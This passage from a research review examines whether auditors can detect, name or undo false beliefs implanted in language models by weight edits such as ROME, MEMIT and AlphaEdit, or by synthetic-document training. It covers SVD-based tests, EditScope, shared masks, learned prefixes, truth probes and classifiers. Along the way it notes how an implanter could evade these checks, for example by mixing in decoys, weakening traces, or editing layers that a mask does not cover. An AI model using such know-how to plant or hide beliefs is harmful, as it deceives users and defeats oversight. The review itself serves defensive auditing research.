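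Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues call such methods "output tracing", and suspected that they favour the extraction stage, where components act on the answer most directly. Lookup-based localization is meant to find the components that first put the fact into the stream. This difference matters for removing a fact, because if an editor blocks the extraction of "basketball" in one kind of sentence, the information is still in the stream, and a differently worded question may bring it out by another route.

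They worked with three open models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and needed a different procedure for each of their two datasets. The first dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. For this dataset, they trained probes to predict the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup stage.

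The answers in the second dataset, CounterFact, are too varied for such probes, so the researchers used path patching, which corrupts the signal along a single connection between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they measured how strongly each MLP block affects the answer through those components, and kept the blocks with the largest effects.

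### How well edits at the lookup stage hold up

Guo and colleagues edited the models by finetuning only the chosen components. They compared the lookup stage with sets of components that had the same number of trainable weights, chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), or at random. They also finetuned all the MLP blocks together, and the whole model.

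Nearly every approach succeeded on the prompts used for training, but the results differed when the researchers asked in another format. In one test, they gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, then asked about the sport in multiple-choice form. Edits at the lookup stage carried over to the new format, and their accuracy on the false answer was more than 40% higher than that of the alternatives. When the researchers instead changed every player of one sport to golf, edits at the lookup stage did only slightly better than the others.

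They also tried to make the models forget which sport every basketball player plays. The table shows the percentage of correct answers afterwards. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last two. MMLU is a broad exam, used here to check for side effects.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
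|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup stage | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

When only the components chosen by attribution patching are trained, the model appears to forget completely on the original prompt, yet it still picks the right sport in about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. That share falls to 11.0% when only the lookup stage is trained, and to 19.6% when the whole model is trained with no localization. The gap between these last two methods is much smaller, and their MMLU scores differ by 1.8 points. Training random components is a weak comparison, because the model hardly forgot anything even on the original prompt.

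The results on CounterFact were similar. Edits at the lookup stage held up best on multiple-choice questions and affected related facts slightly less. They also did best on reworded prompts, except when the researchers edited the facts in four successive batches, where edits to random components did better.

Relearning is a harder test of whether knowledge has gone. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the altered athletes and then asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. In the appendix, however, they describe editing the whole model, all MLP blocks or even random components as competitive with editing the lookup stage on this test. The test also worked for only one of their tasks. On CounterFact, no more than 7%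 of the facts returned with any method, and when a whole sport had been changed to golf, all of them returned with every method.

These experiments support Hase and colleagues' finding that output-based localization is a poor guide for editing. They also show that a different kind of localization can be a good guide, at least in three models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its benefit over editing without localization is clearest when the question changes format and doubtful for relearning. The two kinds of localization also partly overlap. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, the components that causal tracing selected included 36% of the weights in the lookup stage.

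### Later tests of located edits

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowing exactly where a fact is stored helps to remove it. They taught two models facts about invented authors. For the facts they planned to remove, they restricted training to a random 10% of the value vectors (the columns of the matrix $W$ in each MLP block). They then tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of success, changing the original vectors had no significant advantage (the smallest of sixteen p-values was 0.31).

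That seems to contradict Boglioni and colleagues, who found that the method given the true site left the fewest email addresses recoverable. But Lee and colleagues scored their models straight after unlearning, while the advantage that Boglioni and colleagues found appeared after further training. Location may therefore have little effect on a model's immediate outputs but more on what it can relearn. Location may also explain only part of that advantage, because the method given the true site used a different training objective from the other methods.

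In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of choosing which weights to change, including a causal method for which they cite Guo and colleagues. On the models built by Boglioni and colleagues, the causal method beat choosing weights at random under both unlearning objectives. It ranked first of the ten under one objective but eighth under the other. On questions about invented authors, choosing weights at random beat it under both objectives.

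None of this directly tests lookup-based localization. Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues scattered the facts over random weights, so their results can't show whether the lookup stage is special in a model that learned its facts normally. The causal method that Qian and colleagues tested selected single columns of MLP matrices, while Guo and colleagues selected whole blocks. Later work has confirmed that many localization methods are unreliable guides for unlearning, but it has not settled whether the lookup stage is the right place to edit.

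### From better edits to detection

Even if that claim is right, better edits don't directly help an auditor. Guo and colleagues' procedures start from a list of facts and their correct answers, and an auditor with such a list could simply ask the model about each one.

Another of their results is more relevant to auditing. After editing the sport the model associated with some athletes, they trained probes on the unedited athletes and used them to read the edited athletes' sports at every layer. In models edited at components chosen by output tracing, the probes still read the original sport in the early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%, even though the model now gave the false one. An auditor without the original model might therefore catch an edit by looking for subjects on which probes of the early layers disagree with the model's final answer.

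After edits at the lookup stage, the probes found much less trace of the original sport and detected the false one earlier. So an implanter who followed Guo and colleagues' advice would get a belief that holds up better under rewording, and would also remove most of this clue. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all the MLP blocks removed about as much of the clue.

Guo and colleagues did not use the probes to search for unknown edits, which would be hard. Their probes only had to distinguish between three sports, and an auditor would need to pick the right subject area before training any. A disagreement between the early layers and the answer could also come from an ordinary mistake rather than tampering. Boglioni and colleagues cite research showing that language models often store knowledge that they fail to express.

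### Why an auditor's question is different

The second reply does not require a better kind of localization. Whether someone has already changed layer 6 of GPT-J is a separate question from whether changing that layer would be a good way to insert a false fact. ROME can insert the false fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden by editing almost any layer, but an edit at layer 6 changes only the matrix in that layer. The edit would have worked just as well at layer 13, but that doesn't hide the change at layer 6.

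Qian and colleagues tested these questions separately. They put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B by two routes, changing either the model's own weights or a LoRA correction to them. A localization score distinguished the two routes very well (an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance). They then tried to remove 36 facts by each route in turn. The route used to insert the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36.

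That figure is unsurprising if about half the facts went in by each route. LoRA was the better route for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever the fact was, so the score could hardly have beaten chance at predicting the better route. The score would not have helped an editor, but someone who wanted to know where the facts had gone in could have used it to get nearly all of them right.

This is good evidence that an edit site can be easy to identify even when it is the wrong place to intervene. But the test was still far from an audit, because there were only two places to choose between and the researchers already knew that every fact tested was an implant.

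Hase and colleagues drew a similar distinction about their own results, writing that "Causal Tracing answers a different question than model editing does". They did not regard the conclusions of tracing as invalid. If the questions differ, a method's failure to predict where edits will work is not evidence that it will fail to find existing edits.

But the same distinction weakens the advocate's other evidence. Hase and colleagues also said that if the two questions differ, a successful edit cannot confirm a localization. If so, the robustness of Guo and colleagues' edits does not prove that they found where the models store athletes' sports. Guo and colleagues disagree, and propose editing and unlearning as a testbed for interpretability methods. Requiring edits to survive rewording and retraining is a stricter test than checking for one changed answer. Still, Wang and Veitch found that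 equally good edits can exist at unrelated places, so passing even a strict test is convincing only if the researchers have tried hard to pass it with edits elsewhere and failed. The probes are better support for the lookup account, since they showed where the sport becomes readable before anyone edited the models.

This distinction also means that auditors can't assume causal tracing will be useful. It is meant to find where a model stores a belief, and only trials on tampered models can show whether that helps auditors find where the model was edited.

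In such trials, the experimenter plants the edit and knows exactly which weights changed, so a claim to have found it can be checked against them. Most research on localization can't be checked this way. Boglioni and colleagues explain that researchers usually don't know where a model stores a fact, and if they treat one localization method's answer as the truth, they measure only how well other methods agree with it.

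### What a signature would have to do

An edit could therefore leave a recognisable mark. The mark is useful only if it exists in the models people use, looks different from the effects of ordinary training, and survives an implanter's attempts to hide it.

Whether an implanted belief leaves a detectable trace seems to depend on the method and the model. Youssef and colleagues found that the strongest single component of a ROME-edited matrix closely matched the edit in GPT-2 XL (similarity 0.98) but not in Llama 3 (0.20). Boglioni and colleagues' training method left almost nothing for a classifier to recognise.

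Tampering is hard to tell apart from ordinary training. Developers routinely train models further before releasing them, so a sign of later training would flag almost every model. Editing also has legitimate uses, such as updating a model that still names Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, an example from Youssef and colleagues. Making that correction with ROME would leave the same kind of mark as planting a lie, so an auditor could learn from the mark that someone edited the model but not that the new claim is false. The classifier in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) could detect ROME and MEMIT edits from outputs and internal representations, but its task was to separate edited knowledge from unedited knowledge, not malicious edits from legitimate updates.

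In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) identified over 99% of the edited subjects in one test by comparing the weights before and after the edit. They also showed that an editor can mix decoys into the update to obscure which subjects were changed. An auditor with the original weights could still see that the edited matrix is different, but an auditor without them could not make that comparison.

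*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, weakens the traces of an implanted belief. Both measures also affected how far the model adopted the false fact. If hiding a belief usually means weakening it, auditors are in a fairly good position, because the beliefs that matter most would be the easiest to find. But if an implanter can hide the traces without weakening the belief much, a test that finds carelessly implanted beliefs may still miss carefully hidden ones.

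### The points in dispute

Both sides can accept nearly all the measurements so far. What they disagree about comes down to six questions.

1. Does tracing a tampered model's present answer lead to the edit site? The test is to plant edits at many different layers and see whether the trace follows them.

2. Can an auditor who has only the tampered weights recognise an altered matrix? Success on ROME edits in GPT-2 XL would not be enough. The test would have to work on current models, on editing methods it was not designed for, and on beliefs implanted by training, without flagging models that have had only ordinary finetuning.

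3. Do a model's activations differ between an implanted claim and one it learned in the ordinary way? The comparison should include falsehoods from ordinary training, such as popular misconceptions. Otherwise a probe may only be detecting that a claim is false, or that the model is unsure of it.

4. If the original model is available, does a comparison reveal what someone implanted, or only that something changed? The second result would justify suspicion, but the auditor would still have to find the belief.

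5. Do investigators who don't know what to look for succeed more often with internal tools than by questioning the model for the same amount of time? A tool can pass every test above and still fail this one, if questioning finds the same beliefs more cheaply.

6. How much of a belief's strength must an implanter give up to hide it? An answer requires implanters who know which test they face and try to beat it, with both the detection rate and the strength of the belief measured on the same models.

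## Whether an edit can be found in the weights alone

An auditor who has only the tampered model must first detect the edit, which means recognising an altered matrix without knowing what it looked like before. The auditor can then try to name the edit by working out what it inserted, such as the answer "Sweden" for the Autonomous University of Madrid, or undo it so that the model gives its earlier answer again. Researchers have mostly named and undone edits that they had made themselves, so they didn't need to detect them first.

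### Why a strong edit stands out

Most of these methods rely on singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of strength:

$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^T + \dots$$

Each piece measures how far the input points along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies the result by a strength, $\sigma_i$, and writes it along an output direction, $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A ROME edit has the same form, because it also responds to one input direction and writes along one output direction. If the edit is much stronger than anything else in the matrix, it will appear almost unchanged as the first piece.

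A two-by-two example shows how much depends on strength. The identity matrix returns every input as it is. Suppose that someone adds 5 to its lower-left entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit reads the first coordinate of the input and writes to the second coordinate of the output, so its output direction is (0, 1). The edited matrix has strengths of 5.19 and 0.19, and the output direction of its first piece is (0.19, 0.98). The cosine between this direction and the edit's is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone who had never seen the original matrix could identify the edit from the first piece.

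If the added number is 0.5, the strengths are 1.28 and 0.78, and the cosine falls to 0.79. A cosine of 0.79 is a poor clue, because even a vanishingly small edit in the same place would give 0.71. The edit still has rank one, but the decomposition now mixes it with the original matrix.

Real models range between these cases. GPT-2 XL resembles the strong case, since its first piece nearly matches a ROME edit. In GPT-J, Youssef and colleagues measured similarities of 0.77 and 0.45 between the edit and the first two pieces. In Llama 3, none of the first fifteen pieces has an average similarity above 0.37, and the similarities vary so much between edits that different edits probably sit in different pieces.

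### Detecting an altered matrix

The simplest test measures how similar the columns of the matrix $W$ are to each other. Each column is the vector that one entry of the key contributes to the output, and ROME adds some multiple of the same vector to every column. If most of those multiples have the same sign, the edit shifts most columns in the same direction and makes them more alike. Youssef and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of columns, which they call rows because they write the matrix transposed.

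In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the multiples have the same sign. The average similarity in GPT-2 XL is 0.000091 in the unedited matrix and about 0.0096, roughly a hundred times higher, after edits that change the country where something is located. In GPT-J, the same kind of edit raises it about thirteenfold. Edited matrices also stand out from the unedited matrices in all the other layers, so an auditor could find the edited layer by comparing the layers of a single model, without the original model.

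The test fails on Llama 3 because about half the multiples are positive and half are negative, so their effects cancel out and the similarity hardly changes.

General damage to the model shows the same contrast. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. ROME edits to single facts raised it from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. MEMIT hardly raised it in GPT-2 XL either, even with 1,000 facts edited in one batch.

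A second test by Youssef and colleagues partly works on Llama 3. They reasoned that if an edit dominates the strongest pieces of a matrix, removing those pieces should disturb the model more than removing them from an unedited matrix would, even on unrelated text. They had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens each, first with the whole matrix, then without its strongest piece, then without its two strongest, and so on up to fifteen. They then counted the different continuations for each passage.

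With untouched weights, GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations on average, and with edited weights 2.46. For Llama 3 the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

This test is the closest any of this work comes to what an auditor needs. It requires no training, no list of suspicious facts and no guess about the edit's content. But the results are averages, which can differ even when many edited and untouched matrices have similar counts. Youssef and colleagues report neither how many edited matrices the test would catch nor how many untouched ones it would flag. An auditor would also have to know what count is normal for the matrix being tested. Other layers of the same model could provide a comparison, but only if untouched layers all give similar counts.

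### Naming what an edit inserted

Youssef and colleagues had more striking results with EditScope, which names the inserted answer. It works as follows.

1. The researchers make several hundred ROME edits, each to a single fact, and save every edited matrix together with the answer it inserts.

2. They place one of these matrices in the model and give the model five new, meaningless tokens as input. These tokens are the same every time.

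3. They train one layer of the model, leaving the edited matrix as it is, until the model outputs the inserted answer.

4. They repeat this with the other matrices, so that the same trained layer has to work for all of them.

Since the input never changes, the right answer depends only on the edited matrix. If the method works on matrices left out of training, the trained layer must be extracting information about the edit from the weights.

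The training set contained 600 matrices, covering 20 relations such as "is located in" and "plays the sport of". Accuracy on new edits with the same relations, made with ROME or its improved version, r-ROME, ranged from 88.5% in Qwen2.5 to 99.7% in GPT-2 XL. It stayed above 85% in every model on eleven relations absent from training. Youssef and colleagues attribute these results mainly to overfitting, in which a ROME edit gives the inserted answer far too high a probability and so makes it easy to extract.

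The answer is only part of an edited fact, which also has a subject and a relation. Youssef and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the relation from an edited matrix. With two relations to choose from, it was right 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. With thirty, it was right 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time. An auditor who had learned "Sweden" and "is located in" would still not know the subject, but could ask the model where many places are and check those for which it outputs "Sweden".

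EditScope also worked on edits made by some methods that change several matrices. It identified 91% of MEMIT's insertions in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral 7B. It identified over 99% of the insertions made by MEND, which uses an auxiliary network to compute the change to the weights, in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

EditScope identified only 1.9% of the answers inserted with AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama 3, and fewer than 1% for relations absent from its training data. The choice of model doesn't explain this failure, because EditScope identified at least 94% of ROME-type insertions in both. The number of edited matrices doesn't explain it either, since MEMIT, like AlphaEdit, changes five. Youssef and colleagues think the inserted answer is less prominent in the edited model because AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to it.

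AlphaEdit still leaves a mark in the weights, however. The before-and-after comparison by Sun and colleagues also works on AlphaEdit, identifying between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects in batches of 10 to 100 facts. They knew the editing method and chose from a list of candidate subjects. The difference between the two matrices still has low rank, whatever directions AlphaEdit restricts it to. Without the original matrix, EditScope can't separate that change from the much larger matrix that contains it.

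EditScope has a further problem that applies even to ROME. It doesn't need the original of the matrix under test, but every matrix in its training set is the original plus a known edit, so an auditor without the original apparently couldn't build that set. The auditor could instead add known edits to the suspect matrix, but every training example would then also contain the same unknown edit, and the model would probably learn to disregard it. Youssef and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty.

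EditScope doesn't detect whether a matrix has been edited, either. Every matrix in its training data contained an edit, so it wasn't trained to recognise an unedited one and would presumably still produce an answer if given one.

### Undoing an edit by removing the strongest pieces

If an edit is in the strongest pieces of a matrix, deleting those pieces should remove it. In the two-by-two example, deleting the first of the two pieces would also destroy most of what the original matrix did. But the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 pieces, so deleting a few may do little damage.

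Youssef and colleagues tried this on 310 ROME edits per model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model's next token again matched the original model's, and the percentage on which it still gave the edited answer.

| Model | Restored, one piece removed | Restored, best result | Pieces removed for best result | Edit still present at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
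| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

The pattern follows from the similarities above. In GPT-2 XL, where the first piece is nearly identical to the edit, removing that piece is almost enough to undo the edit. In Llama 3, removing the first piece does very little, and the edit disappears only as more pieces are removed. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the edits remain even at the best setting. Removing pieces seems fairly harmless otherwise, since Llama 3 did about as well on six language tasks without the fifteen pieces as with them.

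The scores somewhat overstate how well the reversal works, because they compare only the first token. After Youssef and colleagues reversed an AlphaEdit edit to Llama 3, the model again placed the Autonomous University of Madrid in "the city of Madrid", as it had originally. But for a prompt about the death of the writer Concha Espina, the original model continued with "the age of 70" and the reversed model with "the age of 88". Both continuations begin with the same token, so they count as a match.

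This method works much better against AlphaEdit than EditScope does, but it requires removing many pieces from each edited matrix. The best result for GPT-2 XL was 81%, after removing 475 pieces from each matrix. For Llama 3 it was 64%, after removing 2,162 of 4,096. Llama 3 could evidently produce many of its original answers without the stronger half of these matrices, which fits the earlier evidence that a model doesn't necessarily store a fact in the layer that was edited.

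An auditor would also have to decide how many pieces to remove. Youssef and colleagues could pick the best number because they knew the original answers. For ROME, the exact number matters little beyond about ten pieces. For MEND, it can matter a lot. Removing one piece from each edited matrix in GPT-J restored 71% of the original answers, but removing two restored only 11%.

### One mask for many edits

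Holmov and colleagues asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a mask of zeros and ones, which is multiplied entry by entry with the edited matrix to set some of its weights to zero. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits, swapping in each edit's matrix in turn. The training pushed the mask to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one, to remove no more than about a tenth of the weights, and to keep the model's other outputs close to the original model's.

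The trained masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. Across ROME and MEMIT and three models, they made the original answer more probable than the inserted one for 68% to 82% of edits not used in training. They met a stricter test, matching the original model's top prediction, for 60% to 78%. The ROME masks also worked on relations not seen in training, for 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

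A mask trained on some facts can undo edits to other facts only if the edits have something in common. Only 18% of the weights that the mask removed were among those ROME had altered most, so what the edits share isn't simply their largest changes. The shared weights also matter when ROME makes new edits, since its success rate fell from 98% to 38% when Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place. They suggest that a mask could protect a model from unwanted edits this way. But it would cover only one layer, and Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at nearly any layer, so an attacker could probably avoid the mask.

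In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) later applied the shared mask to more editing methods. The mask restored the original model's top prediction for 71% to 78% of AlphaEdit's edits. Masks trained on one editing method and applied to another restored it for 56% to 79% of edits, so an auditor might not need to know exactly which method an attacker had used.

An auditor could try to use the mask as a detector by asking a model thousands of questions with and without it, then investigating every answer that changed. Holmov and colleagues didn't try this, and the results of Baser and colleagues suggest that it would produce many false leads. When Baser and colleagues applied the masks to unedited models, the share of factual prompts that the models completed correctly fell in 14 of 15 settings. In GPT-2 XL, it fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. Because the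 mask also changes ordinary answers, a changed answer is not by itself a sign of tampering.

### Whether the old fact is still there

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than erase it. They measured how much each part of the model adds to the score of a given answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block added 4.55 to the score of the inserted answer, compared with 0.13 for the original answer before the edit. Attention in later layers then added far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the edited block's contribution rose only modestly, but attention in layers 19 to 21 contributed much more. In both models, the MLP blocks after the edit behaved much as they had for the original fact.

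The mask removed the surge in attention and brought back the original answer. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed because they make later layers attend too strongly to the inserted signal, so the original fact never reaches the output.

There is good evidence that the original answer survives the edit. A mask that only sets weights to zero, and wasn't trained on the facts being tested, could hardly have supplied thousands of correct answers itself. The answer's survival also fits the hypothesis of Hase and colleagues that an edit in one layer can outweigh information stored in others. The evidence that a surge in attention makes the edit succeed is weaker. The mask acts on the edited MLP matrix, so it weakens the inserted signal at its source. The surge would then disappear whether it caused the edit's success or was only an effect of the edit.

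Baser and colleagues reached a similar result without changing the weights. They trained a prefix of sixteen vectors that goes before every prompt and steers the edited model back to its old answers. On facts not used to train it, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction in an average of 80% of cases across three models and five editing methods. Edits made with AlphaEdit were no harder to reverse than the others, at 80% to 85%.

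Part of the explanation is that the prefix changes the key, so the edit responds less strongly. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%. But the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to restore, so this weaker response can't be the whole explanation.

The same prefixes also improved factual recall in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average, so some of the 80% may come from a general push toward well-known facts. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the original knowledge is intact in any particular representation.

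They also searched for prefixes made of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat window. These restored 49% of the original answers on average. An auditor without access to the weights could use such a prefix, but somebody would first have to find it by training on a model with known edits.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the strongest pieces of a matrix, or applying a shared mask, undoes legitimate edits along with malicious ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They suspected that each edit occupies only a few entries within the strongest pieces, so one edit could be removed without disturbing the others.

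Jiang and colleagues take the strongest pieces of the edited matrix and attach an adjustable gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. A gate near 1 preserves its entry, and lower values shrink it. Training sets the gates so that the model's answers about the selected facts match those of a reference model. Jiang and colleagues assume that the original model is unavailable, so their reference is the edited model with its strongest pieces removed completely. A second term in the training discourages changes at any token except the last one of the subject's name, because these editing methods act on that token.

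In one experiment, researchers made 100 edits and then tried to undo 50 of them. For ROME edits to Llama 3 on facts from CounterFact, the model's next token matched the original model's for 28% of the facts selected for reversal before the attempt and 76% after it. For the 50 edits the researchers wanted to keep, the output stayed the same for 84%. Removing the strongest pieces outright would have preserved the output for only 31%.

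AlphaEdit was again harder to handle. In Llama 3, the figures were 50% for the selected facts and 57% for the edits to be kept. On questions from another dataset, zsRE, they were 41% and 49%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a much simpler approach, using AlphaEdit to edit the selected facts back toward the reference model's answers. On CounterFact, this undid the selected edits about as well as the gates did and preserved more of the other edits. The gates preserved more on zsRE, where the same subject often appears in several facts. So edits can be separated to a useful degree, but it is less clear that finding them inside the pieces of the matrix is the best way to do it.

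The method's main limitation for an audit is that it starts from a list of the facts to undo. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier detection step has supplied this list, and they acknowledge that mistakes in that step would carry over.

### What each method presupposes

The table sets out what an auditor would need in order to use each method. "Pieces" are the rank-one pieces of the decomposition.

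| Method | Purpose | Must know the edited layer? | Known edits required | Needs the original model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column similarity | Detecting | No | None | No |
| Counting continuations | Detecting | No, can try each layer | None | No, but needs a normal count to compare with |
| EditScope | Naming | Yes | 600 for training | Apparently, to build the training set |
| Removing the strongest pieces | Undoing | Yes | None | No |
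| Shared mask | Undoing | Yes | 1,000 to 3,000 for training | Yes, for training |
| Learned prefix | Undoing | No | 1,000 for training | Yes, for training |
| Gated pieces | Undoing selected edits | Yes | The facts to be undone | No |

Not knowing which layer was edited makes the search harder but not impossible. An auditor could remove the strongest pieces from each layer in turn, or train a separate version of EditScope for each. But the auditor would have trouble recognising success. If removing pieces from layer 6 changes the university's location from Sweden back to Spain, the auditor will notice only by asking the model about the university.

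The need for the original model is more awkward, because an auditor who has it can usually just subtract its weights from the suspect model's and has little reason to train a mask. These methods would be most useful for a model that has had further training since it was copied from a known original, because subtraction would then show changes everywhere. An auditor could train EditScope or a mask on the original and apply it to the suspect model. We don't yet know whether this would work, because Youssef and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues tested their methods on edits made directly to the original models.

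The methods that need neither the original model nor a set of known edits are therefore the most relevant, but they have the weakest evidence. Column similarity fails on Llama 3, and Youssef and colleagues ran the continuation test only on ROME edits. AlphaEdit edits would be harder to detect with this test, because if hundreds of pieces must be removed before an edit disappears, removing fifteen may not disturb the model much more than usual.

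### Beliefs implanted by training

All of these experiments use direct edits. None of the five papers tests its methods on beliefs implanted with synthetic documents, which are more convincing, so they don't show whether the methods would miss such beliefs. The papers also don't test models that have had only ordinary finetuning, so they don't show whether the methods would wrongly flag those models.

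Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs with LoRA corrections, which have low rank. A strong enough correction could show up among the strongest pieces of the decomposition, much as a ROME edit does. But developers also use LoRA for ordinary finetuning, and those corrections have the same form, so the decomposition might reveal that someone had trained the model but not what the training was for.

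A correction spread over many matrices could also be weak in each one, like adding 0.5 instead of 5 to the identity matrix. EditScope also depends on the inserted answer being much too probable. Synthetic documents present a claim in many contexts and wordings, so there may be no single answer for the method to extract.

Filling the second gap would take little work. Many published models have been finetuned without any implanted edit, and running the column and continuation tests on a few hundred of them would show how often the tests wrongly flag ordinary finetuning as an edit.

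## Whether implanted beliefs look different from learned ones in the model's activations

An auditor who finds nothing odd in the weights can still run the model on a particular claim and examine the activations. If the model processes implanted claims differently from those it learned normally, the activations might show the difference, whichever weights the implanter changed. Some researchers have looked for this difference with truth probes, which estimate from the activations whether a model treats a statement as true. Others have trained classifiers to recognise edited facts.

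### How a truth probe works

A truth probe takes the activation vector $a$ that the model computes for a statement, usually at the last token, and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^T a + b)}}$$

Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. This works only if a flat boundary in the space of activations separates most of the true statements from most of the false ones. The vector $w$ then points from the false side to the true side.

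Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, using layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B and 200 statements that assign an entity to a category. A typical item describes Líneas Aéreas La Urraca as a Colombian airline and offers two possible topics, only one of which fits. The topic added to the description determines whether the statement is true or false. They checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple facts, then applied it to claims they had implanted.

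The probe's training set covered airlines and other entities about which the model had no implanted beliefs, so the probe learned how the model represents statements it takes to be true. Its classification of a new claim therefore indicates whether the model takes the claim to be true, rather than whether the claim is true. If someone has successfully implanted the belief that cakes are baked at 450°F, a good probe should classify that claim as true.

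A mismatch between the probe and the model's answer is therefore more useful to an auditor than agreement. If the model answers 450°F while the probe classifies the claim as false, the model may "know" the real temperature without expressing it, as Slocum and colleagues put it in their summary of the work. But role-play could produce the same mismatch. When the probe and the answer agree, the auditor learns nothing about whether the belief came from, say, a cookbook with the wrong temperature or 40,000 invented documents.

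*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether SDF worked is essentially the same problem as establishing whether any model holds any belief, and is open to the same doubts about role-play and context.

### Classifiers trained to recognise edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from Youssef's group, studies how to tell whether a fact stated by an edited model came from pretraining or from a later edit.

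The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which works like MEND but can insert many facts at once. They made 1,000 edits in each setting, using facts from either zsRE or CounterFact, and kept the edits that still worked on a reworded prompt, which left as few as 127 in one setting.

For each fact, they recorded the last layer's activation vector at the last token and the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They fed both to AdaBoost, a standard method that trains a series of small decision trees, each focusing on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

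| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 72.5 | 53.6 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 70.4 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |
| Control (no edits) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 46.2 |

The control used the same facts but took the features from the unedited model. Its scores were no better than chance, so the classifier was not just recognising which questions the researchers had chosen to edit.

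ROME edits are easy to spot mainly because the edited model assigns them unusually high probabilities. Holmov and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045. The inserted answers averaged 0.87 after a ROME edit and 0.61 after a MEMIT edit. MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, which narrows the gap. On CounterFact, the classifier did better against MEND with the probabilities alone (73.0 and 76.5) than with the activations added.

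Overconfidence may be a poor clue in newer models. In Llama 3.2, Holmov and colleagues found that ROME raised the average probability only from 0.000025 to 0.0002. That difference was about a third of the typical spread, compared with nearly four times the spread in GPT-2 XL. Such tiny probabilities are odd for successful edits, so the measurement method may be partly responsible. But tests on the weights that work on GPT-2 XL also tend to fail on Llama. AlphaEdit came out too late for the classifier study to include, and its edits would probably be harder to detect because it seems to overfit less.

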